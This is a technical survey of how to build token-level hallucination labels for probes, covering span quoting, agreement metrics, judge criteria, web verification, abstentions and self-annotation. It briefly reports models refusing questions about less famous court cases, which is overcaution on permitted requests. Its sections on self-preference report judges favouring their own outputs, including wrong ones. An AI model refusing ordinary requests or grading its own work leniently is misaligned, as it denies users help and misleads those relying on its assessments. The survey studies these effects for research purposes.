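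Models can misquote very often. In *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025) gave models 186 claims in Czech or Slovak, each with a document, and asked for the shortest passages that supported the claim. The prompt required exact quotations, but nothing enforced this. Mixtral 8x7B produced invalid output for 61.8% of the samples. Larger models generally did better, and Qwen2.5-72B did best, but gpt-oss-120b did surprisingly badly. These are open models from 2025 or earlier working in two smaller languages, so a leading model of late 2026 should fail much less often when quoting English.

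A pipeline should at least query the annotator again before discarding a quotation it can't find, and count the ones it discards. Ignoring differences in spacing, capitalization and quotation mark style is fairly safe. Looser matching is risky because "1911" and "1917" differ by only one character. If the quotation still can't be found, leaving the whole response out of training is safer than treating the missing item as correct.

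### Why some spans are long

Most spans in Obeso and colleagues' data are short. In responses by Llama-3.1-8B, the median length is 5 tokens and the 90th percentile is 13. A random sample of 50 includes "1948", "Justice Scalia" and "Fama, 1970", as well as a much longer claim that the U.S. Senate never ratified a treaty because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it.

Long spans often come from relational errors, in which every person, place or date is real but the connection between them is false. One example from the paper is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, so if the person was never a member, no single word is invented, and the annotator marks the whole phrase.

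Some relational errors have a natural location. For Twain's birthplace, replacing "Hartford" would correct the sentence. The error in the claim about Senator Jackson is harder to locate, because the treaty may have been ratified or may have failed for another reason, and each correction would change different words.

A long span labels many harmless tokens as errors, including "U.S. Senate" in this case. Obeso and colleagues partly compensate with a training loss that tolerates over-long spans. Guidelines can also help, for instance with an instruction to mark the shortest text whose replacement would make the sentence true.

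### How much the position matters

Orgad and colleagues ran their 2024 comparison of token positions on ten datasets, and also tried the token just after the exact answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the AUCs were:

| Dataset | Last token of response | Last token of exact answer | One token later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
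| HotpotQA with documents | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions with documents | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Movies (who played a role) | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Math | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Winobias (pronouns and professions) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Winogrande (pronouns, common sense) | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| NLI (does one sentence imply another) | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| IMDB (sentiment of film reviews) | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

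The exact answer gave higher scores on all ten datasets, by 0.04 to 0.18. Reading one token too late lowered the score by at most 0.04, so a small error in that direction does little harm. Orgad and colleagues report worse results from the first token of the answer and the token before it than from the answer's last token.

The advantage varies by model. On TriviaQA it was 0.14 for Mistral-7B-Instruct but only 0.02 for Llama3-8b-Instruct and 0.01 for the base version of Mistral-7B. On the movie questions, the last token of the response was slightly better for both base models.

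Later work mostly agrees that the end of a response is a poor place to probe. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) attributes this to responses that drift off the subject or repeat themselves. Its probes read the last token of the first sentence, because models often state their answer there, and this worked better than reading the last token of the response. This method needs no annotator, but it fails when the answer comes later. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also focuses on exact answer tokens, but it does so because of Orgad and colleagues' result, so it is weaker evidence than an independent test would be.

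*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) seems to conflict with this. It used RAGTruth, a dataset with hallucinations marked token by token, and found that the first token of a hallucinated span is easier to detect than the later ones. The two findings may be compatible. A probe that classifies a whole answer may need the complete name, since "New" could begin "New Haven" or "New York". A probe that detects where a hallucination starts may get the strongest signal from the first token, because the later tokens are largely determined by it. If so, where a span starts matters for token-level probes. Marking "born in Hartford" instead of "Hartford" would put the first error label on "born", a word the model could predict confidently.

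*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to using fixed token positions at all, because nobody knows in advance which token will determine whether a statement is true. It argues that the probe should learn to find the relevant token. With a probe trained on exact answer tokens, someone also has to locate the answer each time the probe is used, unless it scores every token as the model writes.

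### Scoring agreement between spans

Measuring how well an annotator marks spans is harder than measuring how well it labels a fixed list of items. Suppose the gold set marks "born in Hartford", which has 16 characters, and the annotator marks only "Hartford", which has 8. Three common scores give very different results:

- Exact matching gives 0, because the boundaries differ.
- Character overlap gives a precision of 8/8 and a recall of 8/16, for an F1 of 0.67.
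- Span overlap, which accepts any shared character, gives 1.

Researchers may also require both annotators' labels to agree. A "hard" score counts an overlap only if they chose the same error category, while a "soft" score ignores the category.

Cohen's kappa is a poor measure of agreement on spans. It needs a fixed set of items that both annotators have labelled (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025, *LLMs as Span Annotators*), but here each annotator decides how many spans there are and where they go. Kappa also depends on counting the cases that both annotators rejected (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-Features*), and a text has no definite number of spans that nobody marked.

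Using tokens as the items makes kappa computable, but it adds little. Let $a$ be the number of tokens that both annotators marked, $b$ and $c$ the numbers that only one of them marked, and $d$ the number that neither marked. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}.$$

In a long response with few errors, $d$ is much larger than the other three counts, and kappa approaches $2a/(2a+b+c)$, which is the F1 score on tokens. Both measures let one long span outweigh several short ones.

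F1 gives no credit when both annotators correctly mark nothing, or when two spans nearly touch. Kasner and colleagues therefore report two further measures. The first, gamma, pairs up the two annotators' spans and scores how far each pair differs in position and category, with a correction for chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and can fall below 0. The second is for texts where at least one annotator marked nothing. It equals $1/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of spans the other annotator marked, so two empty annotations score 1 and three spans against none score 0.25.

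### How well models mark spans

Kasner and colleagues compared six models with people on three tasks: finding errors in texts generated from data such as weather forecasts, finding translation errors, and finding propaganda techniques in news articles. On the generated texts, the strongest models agreed with crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other. They did much worse on propaganda, where the best agreement score (gamma) was 0.16, compared with 0.31 between experts. Without written guidelines, Llama 3.3's F1 in a preliminary test on the generated texts fell from 0.20 to 0.11.

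The researchers also judged a sample of annotations without knowing who had made them. They rated 49.5% of the models' annotations and 45.3% of the crowdworkers' as correct. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the models' sample included propaganda and the crowdworkers' did not. The researchers also sampled equally from every category of error, so rare and difficult categories count for more than they would in ordinary use. Even so, matching crowdworkers is clearly a low standard on this task.

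Almaghout and colleagues found a wider gap in October 2026. On a set of translations from 2025 covering 14 language pairs, the character-overlap F1 was 0.43 between people but only 0.16 to 0.18 between models and people. On an older set with two language pairs, people again scored 0.43, and the models scored 0.27 to 0.39. The method probably lowered the models' scores a little, because people highlighted the text directly, while the program placed each model's quotation at its first match, which will sometimes have been the wrong one.

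Jarolím and colleagues got the opposite result on evidence passages. Two people had a token-level F1 of 48 out of 100 with each other, and the best two models scored 55 and 56 against one of them. But the models' scores leave out every sample on which the model's output was invalid, and those samples may well have been harder.

The translation data only partly support the idea that the models score low because people also disagree about boundaries and there is no true span to find. When any shared character counts as agreement, the score between people on the 2025 set rises only from 0.43 to 0.45. This suggests that people mostly disagree about which passages contain errors rather than where the errors begin and end, though the comparison is rough because the two scores weight long spans differently. The models' scores rise much more, to 0.30 or 0.31, so boundary differences and misplaced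 quotations seem to account for much more of their shortfall than of the disagreement between people.

Names and dates are also easier to delimit than awkward translations. Ventirozos and colleagues had people mark car features in advertisements, and agreement among three annotators reached an F1 of 84.7%. That figure somewhat overstates agreement, since the annotators all started from spans that a model had already marked. But when the researchers later tested a small model on finding a given feature, it made only 77 boundary errors, against 962 misses and 674 false alarms. For concrete items like these, missing an item is a much bigger risk than getting its boundaries slightly wrong.

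Disagreement between people affects how to interpret a low F1, since no annotator can be expected to match one person's boundaries better than another person would. But it doesn't make the labels any better for training. If half of an annotator's spans are wrong, a probe learns from the wrong ones even if a person would have made similar mistakes.

Some differences in span boundaries don't affect the probe. A probe that reads the last token of each span gets identical training data from "born in Hartford" and "Hartford" because both end on the same token, but "Hartford, Connecticut" ends on a different token and would give it a different hidden state. A researcher who already has a gold set can check how often the annotator's span and the gold span select the same token for the probe to read.

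## Verifying each item: the criterion and the evidence

After a program locates an item in the response, the annotator has to decide whether the item is correct. That decision depends on the criterion for an error and on what the annotator can check the item against. Papers often don't state their criterion, although in one experiment the choice of criterion changed the labels of about a third of the answers.

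### Two definitions of a hallucination

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Connecticut?", the reference answer is "Hartford", and the target model writes "Hartford, which lies on the Connecticut River". The detail about the river is true, but the reference doesn't mention it.

Whether this answer contains a hallucination depends on which of two definitions the annotator uses. Under reference faithfulness, the reference must support everything in the answer. Under factual correctness, the answer must not contradict the reference or make a false specific claim. Valjakka and colleagues express both definitions as formulas, which amount to

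$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \iff \text{for some } c \in C,\; R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \iff \text{for some } c \in C,\; R \models \neg c \;\text{ or }\; c \text{ is specific and false}$$

Here $C$ is the set of claims in the answer, $c$ is a single claim and $R$ is the set of reference answers. The double arrow means "exactly when", and the value 1 stands for a hallucination. $R \not\models c$ means the reference answers don't support the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ means they contradict it. A specific claim is one that can be checked, such as a claim that gives a name, date or number.

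| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Hartford" | 0 | 0 |
| "Hartford, founded in 1900" (false) | 1 | 1 |
| "New Haven" | 1 | 1 |
| "Hartford, which lies on the Connecticut River" (true) | 1 | 0 |

The definitions disagree only on the last answer. A true reference never supports a false claim, so as long as the reference is true, the definitions can disagree only about true claims that the reference doesn't support. So if a researcher wants factual correctness and the annotator applies reference faithfulness perfectly, every error will be a false positive.

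Reference faithfulness is often the right criterion for summaries and for answers based on supplied documents. CH-Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their probes to detect text that the source document doesn't support. The criterion works poorly for trivia datasets, because the reference is only a few words long and leaves out nearly every other true statement.

Both definitions apply to a whole answer, whereas a probe reads particular tokens. Under factual correctness, "Hartford, founded in 1900" gets the label 1, but a probe on the exact answer would read the hidden state at "Hartford", and that part of the answer is correct. For this kind of probe, the annotator should judge only the extracted answer. This also removes most of the disagreement between the definitions, because "Hartford" alone contains no additional details.

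### How much the criterion changes the labels

Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered all 300, giving 900 answers. One person labelled every answer for factual correctness, using the reference first and outside sources if the reference didn't settle a claim. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 271 (a kappa of 0.81).

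Seven LLM judges then labelled the answers. The first prompt defined a hallucination by reference faithfulness and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The second used factual correctness, with a decision tree and an explicit rule that a detail missing from the reference is not a contradiction. These are the results on Mistral-7B's 300 answers, with false positives and false negatives in brackets:

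| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual-correctness prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 (144 / 0) | 0.619 (40 / 17) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.194 (117 / 2) | 0.626 (32 / 24) |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.389 (72 / 19) | 0.601 (23 / 37) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 (28 / 18) | 0.706 (24 / 20) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 (60 / 33) | 0.496 (15 / 61) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 (89 / 28) | 0.428 (34 / 52) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.278 (65 / 43) | 0.218 (2 / 117) |

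The human annotator found hallucinations in 153 of these answers. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 reported them in 297, so it accepted only three answers.

That doesn't make GPT-5.4 a weak judge, because it may have followed the instructions more literally than Claude Opus 4.7, which seems to have accepted many true additions although the prompt told it to flag them. The experiment can't show which model judges faithfulness better, because nobody labelled the answers by that criterion. But it does show that a strong judge can produce almost useless labels if its prompt defines the wrong criterion.

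A good definition isn't enough for a weak judge. With the factual-correctness prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 117 of Mistral-7B's 153 hallucinations. Yet all seven judges, including Llama-3-8B, had passed a check on six simple cases, one of which was a correct answer with a true addition. Passing such a check is therefore weak evidence of how a judge will do on real answers.

The factual-correctness prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have helped by itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers wrote a short version of it and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt. GPT-5-mini then labelled all 900 answers with each of the four prompts. False positives are in brackets:

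| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference faithfulness | 0.409 (266) | 0.305 (317) |
| Factual correctness | 0.714 (60) | 0.739 (56) |

Changing the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and by 0.43 with structured ones. Adding structure made little difference when the criterion was factual correctness. It lowered agreement when the criterion was faithfulness, perhaps because the judge applied the unwanted criterion more strictly. Adding rules for unusual cases to the factual-correctness prompt brought no consistent improvement.

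This experiment changed the criterion and the evidence together. The faithfulness prompts banned outside knowledge and the factual-correctness prompts did not, so some of the gain may come from the judge's use of outside knowledge. The criterion and the evidence are hard to separate, because the reference "Hartford" alone doesn't show whether the city lies on a river.

A further test confirmed that additions cause many of the false positives. The researchers took 140 answers that both people had labelled correct and had GPT-5.6 Sol delete everything except the core answer, without adding or changing any words. Human checkers rejected two of the shortened answers. Of the remaining 138, GPT-5-mini with the faithfulness prompt wrongly flagged 73 before shortening and 32 after. Judging only the extracted answer should help in the same way, but 32 out of 138 is still a high error rate, so the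 criterion in the prompt matters for short answers too.

Long answers remain difficult to judge even with the right criterion. The three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A long answer contains more claims, and a mistake about any one of them can change the label.

### Word overlap and entailment models

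Some researchers label answers without an LLM judge. Valjakka and colleagues list four 2024 papers on hallucination detection that count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score passes a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5. Two of those papers propose detectors that use a model's internal states, as probes do.

ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, and in its usual form returns the F1 score of that overlap. If the answer is "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" and the reference is "Hartford", one of the answer's six words matches. Precision is 1/6 and recall is 1, so the score is

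$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{6} \times 1}{\frac{1}{6} + 1} \approx 0.29.$$

This correct answer would fail even the lower threshold. Such thresholds make more sense when the target model answers in one or two words.

The thresholds that best fitted the human labels were far lower, between 0.03 and 0.07. At these thresholds, ROUGE-L does little more than check whether the answer contains some of the reference's words, so many wrong answers pass. On Mistral-7B's answers, it produced 83 false negatives and 6 false positives. Its kappa was between 0.40 and 0.48 for the three target models, even though the researchers chose the thresholds on the same answers they tested on.

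Entailment models, which predict whether one text implies another, fail in the opposite direction. At a threshold of 0.5, an 11-billion-parameter model that predicted whether the reference implied the answer made 468 false positives and 6 false negatives on the 900 answers, and its kappa was never above 0.06. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that applies reference faithfulness. Very short references may have worsened the results, since "Hartford" doesn't strictly imply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". Lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised kappa only to between 0.22 and 0.40.

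### Where the evidence comes from

An annotator that applies factual correctness needs some way to find out what is true. There are four main sources of evidence:

| Evidence | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Questions with one short answer | It doesn't cover additional details |
| Web search | Names, dates and citations in long responses | Obscure facts may leave little trace |
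| Annotator's memory | Well-known facts | Plausible falsehoods can pass |
| Annotator's own reasoning | Mathematics and code | The annotator can make a mistake of its own |

Researchers often combine these sources of evidence. The human annotator in the experiment above had references and outside sources, while the judges had only the reference in their prompts and relied on memory for everything else. Memory is the easiest source to use because it needs no search, but it is the riskiest for obscure facts.

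Obeso and colleagues check short trivia answers against references and long responses using web search. For trivia, the target model answers each question five times, and an LLM judge compares every answer with the reference. A question stays in the dataset only if all five answers are right or all five are wrong. This should remove many doubtful labels, but it also removes questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so a probe tested on the rest may score higher than it would in ordinary use.

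### Checking names and dates by web search

For long responses, the pipeline of Obeso and colleagues works as follows:

1. The researchers collect prompts that should produce many checkable details. They start with LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and add about ten times as many. The new prompts include questions on 1,000 narrow topics, requests for biographies and for text with citations, and questions about landmark court cases. Each question ends with a request for as many specific names, numbers, dates and other details as possible.
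2. The target model writes one response to each prompt, up to 2,048 tokens long.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the prompt and the response, and can search the web. It lists the people, organizations, places, dates, quantities and citations in the response, copying the smallest possible span for each.
4. It looks for evidence and labels each span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information", with a short explanation.
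5. A program discards the spans that don't match the response. It gives the label 0 to "Supported" spans and 1 to spans with either of the other labels.

The prompts affect which errors end up in the probe's training data. Asking for as many details as possible probably makes a model invent more than it would in an ordinary conversation. That is useful for training, but the share of errors in the dataset is then a poor guide to the error rate in normal use. The legal prompts cover only landmark cases because the models often refused to answer questions about less famous ones, so the legal items are probably easier to verify than those a lawyer would ask about.

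The annotation prompt requires an item to be correct in its context, not merely to exist. Hartford is a real city, but it is wrong as Mark Twain's birthplace. The annotator must also ignore small technicalities, look for things the model has clearly made up, and be skeptical of obscure or highly specific claims. Under these instructions, the annotator could pass a slightly wrong date in a famous person's biography and flag a correct date in an obscure person's biography. The label 1 is therefore closer to "probably made up" than to "false".

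### Items that the annotator can't verify

The annotator is supposed to choose "Insufficient Information" when it can't tell from its own knowledge or the sources whether a claim is true. The pipeline converts this label to 1, which marks a hallucination, so a true claim that nobody has put online is labeled as a hallucination in the training data.

To see the effect of this choice, suppose 1,000 items include 800 true ones and 200 false ones. The annotator confirms 700 of the true items and refutes 120 of the false ones, but can't settle the other 180. There are three ways to treat those 180 items:

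| Treatment of unsettled items | True items labelled as errors | False items labelled as correct | Items left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Count as correct | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Leave out | 0 | 0 | 180 |

Counting them as errors catches every false item, but a third of the 300 error labels are wrong. The wrong labels are all on obscure facts, so the noise depends on the sample. A probe could then learn to detect obscurity, and it would still score well on test labels from the same pipeline.

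Leaving out the unsettled items gives clean labels in this example, but it also removes the obscure items from both the training and test sets, and those are the ones a user is least able to check. The training program has to skip the tokens in an unsettled span, because deleting the span from the list would label them as correct.

It is reasonable to count some unsettled items as errors. A real journal article nearly always leaves a trace online and an invented one usually doesn't, so failing to find an article is strong evidence that it doesn't exist. But the number of patients in an old clinical trial may appear only in a document that the search engine can't read, so failing to find that number is weaker evidence that it's wrong.

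Suppose a fifth of all items are false, and a search finds nothing for 95% of false items of either kind. For true items, suppose it finds nothing for 5% of articles and 60% of patient numbers. When the search fails, the probability that the article is invented is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.95}{0.2 \times 0.95 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.83,$$

but for the patient number the same calculation gives only 0.28. It would therefore be reasonable to count missing citations as errors and leave out missing quantities.

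The number of true items the pipeline mislabels will depend on how obscure they are. It flagged about one in six correct items even on rewritten Wikipedia passages, which should be relatively easy to check. Researchers who build a similar dataset should store all three labels so that they can train and test the probe under each treatment.

### Checking claim by claim

An older approach divides a response into separate factual claims and checks each one. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) measures the share of a text's claims that a knowledge source such as Wikipedia supports. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, then checks it with web searches.

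The rewriting helps verification but causes problems for a token-level probe. Suppose a response says, "Twain was born in 1835. He married 35 years later." The second sentence might become the claim "Mark Twain married in 1870", which is much easier to look up, but "1870" doesn't occur in the response. If the claim were false, the program would still need to label the words that express it, but couldn't find them by searching the response for "1870".

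Obeso and colleagues also point out that checking claims separately takes a lot of computation, since one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. Their annotator instead checks all the items in a response from a single prompt. This takes less computation, but the annotator probably examines each item less thoroughly.

More recent datasets attach labels to the original text. *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels individual entities in biographies instead of whole sentences or paragraphs. The web-search pipeline above builds on this approach and applies it to far more text.

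Listing claims still has an advantage for relational errors, because the annotator has to consider each claimed connection. An annotator that looks for suspicious names may overlook a false connection between real names. A pipeline could combine the two methods by having the annotator check rewritten claims and quote the words in the response that make each false claim false.

Valjakka and colleagues note that dividing a text into claims doesn't settle which definition of a hallucination applies. An annotator that marks every claim Wikipedia doesn't support as an error is applying reference faithfulness with Wikipedia as a very large reference, so true facts missing from Wikipedia will count as errors.

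### Errors in mathematics and code

The annotator has to follow the reasoning to find a wrong step in a calculation, since a web search is of little use. The final answer provides a partial check.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, used this approach to label individual tokens. GPT-4o-mini solved mathematics problems, and four other models marked the fragments of each solution that they considered wrong. A program mapped the fragments to tokens and combined the four models' labels into one score per token.

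The models often altered the text they were supposed to quote, especially its formulas and paragraph breaks. Of GPT-4.1's fragments, 96% matched the original exactly, compared with only 27% of a small DeepSeek model's. The researchers then had another model, o4-mini, restore the original text in up to three rounds, after which at least 96% of each model's fragments matched.

The final answer helps to find missed errors. If it is wrong but no annotator has marked an error, either the annotators missed one or the reference answer is wrong. The researchers discarded such solutions. This check doesn't show whether the annotators marked the right step. It also can't detect a missed error if they marked something else, or if a faulty solution reaches the right answer.

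The researchers estimated the annotators' accuracy by comparing their labels with those of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3. On wrong solutions to problems from the Math-500 test set, GPT-4.1 had a token-level F1 of 47 out of 100 and o4-mini had 71, so both often missed errors or marked the wrong tokens. They made few false marks on correct solutions, where both left more than 98% of tokens unmarked.

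People rated the stronger models' labels 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science and 4.55 for code. This is encouraging, but the raters had help from another model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, and were judging existing labels. They might have marked different tokens if they had started with an unmarked solution.

For mathematics, an annotation prompt also has to state whether to mark only the original mistake or everything that follows from it. Suppose a solution contains 7 × 8 = 54 and then 54 + 6 = 60. The second calculation is valid, but its result is wrong because of the first. Marking only the original mistake seems better for a probe that should show where the reasoning went wrong. For a probe that should warn users about unreliable results, the final answer also needs the label 1.

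Errors in code may need their own labels. In this study, a detector trained only on mathematics had an F1 of 49 on wrong solutions from a programming test set. Adding labelled code to the training data raised this to 74 and left its score on mathematics unchanged. The detector was a separate model that read the finished text, not a probe on GPT-4o-mini.

### Refusals and hedged answers

Some responses are neither right nor wrong. If the target model says "I am not sure", it has made no false claim, but it hasn't answered the question either. Researchers treat such responses in different ways:

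- Valjakka and colleagues label them 0, since their label marks hallucinations and not unhelpful answers.
- Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CHORD*, a method for detecting hallucinations across different models, label explicit abstentions as truthful.
- Orgad and colleagues leave refusals out.
- Obeso and colleagues remove explicit refusals from their biography responses. In a separate test on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they use a third category, "not attempted".

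Counting abstentions as correct can inflate a probe's score, because "I am not sure" is easy to recognize. Suppose a probe is meant to score wrong answers higher than right ones, and has an AUC of 0.80. If a researcher adds as many abstentions as there are right answers, and the probe scores all of them below every wrong answer, the AUC rises to 0.90 even though the probe is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

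A test on SimpleQA shows why it is useful to label abstentions separately from correct and incorrect answers. The researchers stopped Llama-3.3-70B and replaced its answer with an abstention whenever a probe's score passed a threshold. The share of questions the model attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell from about 21% to 10%. Counting abstentions as truthful would hide this loss, because the share of truthful responses would rise from about 45% to 91%.

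Hedged answers are harder to classify because they do contain a claim. "Probably New Haven" expresses uncertainty but still gives the wrong city. Under the factual-correctness prompt that Valjakka and colleagues wrote, it counts as a hallucination, because the judge first decides whether the core answer conflicts with the reference, and considers whether the response is a refusal or an expression of uncertainty only if there is no conflict. If the order were reversed, the same answer would count as correct. Deng and colleagues label an answer as hallucinated if it "commits to" something that doesn't match the reference, which leaves more room for disagreement about a word like "probably".

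Vague answers need a rule too. "A city in New England" is true of Hartford, so it isn't a hallucination under factual correctness, but it contains no exact answer for a probe to read. The safest approach is to have the annotator choose between "correct", "wrong" and "no answer", and to tell it to judge a hedged guess by the answer given. Researchers can then leave the "no answer" responses out of the probe's training data and report how common they are.

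## Choosing the annotator: the same model, a similar one or a stronger one

The best annotator for one step may be a poor choice for another. A target model that incorrectly wrote that Mark Twain was born in Hartford can still extract "Hartford" as its answer, but it will probably also mark that answer as correct when verifying it from memory.

This suggests that self-annotation should suit some tasks better than others:

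| Task | What the annotator needs | Should self-annotation work? |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting an answer or quoting a span | Accurate reading and copying | Yes, and a program can check the copy |
| Comparing an answer with a reference | Accurate reading and the right criterion | Yes, if the model is a competent judge |
| Checking an item by web search | Good searches and sound use of the results | It depends on the model's skill with search |
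| Checking an item from memory | Knowledge of the fact | Poorly, especially on the model's own errors |

The extraction results fit this, since small models returned valid strings for at least 95% of their own responses. The evidence on verification is more mixed.

### Asking the target model to grade itself

Obeso and colleagues tested whether a model can detect its own hallucinations when asked directly. After the target model wrote a response, they quoted one sentence from it in the same conversation and asked, yes or no, whether the sentence contained a hallucination. They used only sentences whose annotated items were all supported or all hallucinated, with equal numbers of each kind.

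The models' AUCs were between 0.81 and 0.89 on short trivia answers, but fell to between 0.58 and 0.68 on long responses. Llama-3.3-70B did substantially better than Llama-3.1-8B. An annotator producing training labels would have an AUC of 0.68 if it caught 60% of hallucinated sentences and wrongly flagged 24% of supported ones.

A bad prompt probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the researchers tried many prompts and kept the best one. They also fine-tuned the models to answer this question, using 10,000 samples for the long responses, but that helped only slightly. They didn't train the models to reason before answering, which they mention as a possible improvement.

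The experiment doesn't show that self-annotation itself is the problem, because no other model answered the same questions from memory. A different model of the same size might have done just as badly on obscure details. Errors in the reference labels, which came from Claude with web search, may also have lowered the scores. But probes did better on the same long-form task, so the hidden states seem to contain information about errors that is missing from the model's yes-or-no answers. This is a good reason to train a probe and to avoid using those answers as its labels.

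### Judging one's own answers against a reference

A reference answer makes self-verification easier because the judge no longer has to recall the core fact. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, two of the seven judges, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, had also written some of the answers. Their error counts give the share of hallucinations that each small judge missed under the factual-correctness prompt:

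| Judge | Llama-3-8B's answers | Gemma-2-9B's answers | Mistral-7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63% (own) | 51% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 33% (own) | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26% | 31% | 34% |

Llama-3-8B missed more of its own hallucinations than of Gemma's, although the other two judges found Llama's slightly easier to catch. Llama may therefore judge its own answers more leniently. Gemma shows no sign of this, since its results on the first two sets of answers are close to those of Qwen, which wrote none of them.

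Valjakka and colleagues include these self-judging rows for completeness and don't treat them as evidence that self-evaluation is unbiased. The rows don't establish a bias either, because there are only two self-judging models, each set contains between 114 and 153 hallucinations, and some models' errors are harder to catch than others. Llama's apparent leniency nearly disappears under the faithfulness prompt, where it missed 27% of its own hallucinations and 25% of Gemma's. It is clearer that Llama-3-8B judged all the models' answers badly with the factual-correctness prompt, so its weakness as a judge mattered more than which model had written the answers.

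### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A model may miss its own error because it lacks the relevant fact, or because it has the fact and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the model's own turn, which the model then continues, or in the user's message. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message has the knowledge but doesn't apply it to its own text.

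Tsui measures this with a "blind spot":

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. At that average, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own turn. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which is further evidence that the models could have corrected these errors.

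Annotation may not benefit much from the obvious precaution of starting a new conversation and presenting the response as a text to check. Obeso and colleagues left the response in the model's own turn because that format gave the best results of those they tried.

Starting a new conversation also doesn't give the model facts it lacks. Tsui showed models errors they had made naturally in mathematics and factual text, presented as external input, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed some because they lacked the relevant knowledge and others because they failed to use it. Natural errors like these are the ones that most need labels when training a probe.

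### Preference for one's own text

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs over other models' outputs. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs attributed to other models, so the difference can't come from the quality of the text. Self-preference varies between judges in both size and direction. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and found differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark.

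A strong model might also favor its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the correct answer is known. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which only one answer was correct.

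Much of the preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in these cases on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on the factual questions. Stronger models made fewer errors, but when they were wrong, they chose their own answer more often than weaker models did.

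For probe labels, the second result matters more. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, then accepts all of those answers and 86 of its 100 wrong ones. Its labels are 91.4% accurate overall, but they catch only 14% of the errors. (This borrows the 86% from a choice between two answers, and a judge that sees only one answer may behave differently.)

Chen and colleagues can't tell how much of this comes from a preference for the model's own text, because a model that arrived at a wrong answer might prefer the same answer from anyone. Reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem for every judge, and it helped more in mathematics and code than on factual questions. This may be because reasoning can expose a faulty calculation but can't supply a date the model doesn't know.

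### Errors shared by different models

Using a different model as annotator avoids self-preference in the strict sense, but the two models may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among the three wrong options. Two Llama models, one of them built on a text model related to the other, matched 97% of the time.

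On this leaderboard, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy had a larger effect. Sharing a company raised the agreement rate by 0.022, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by 0.055. Strong models from different companies can therefore share many errors.

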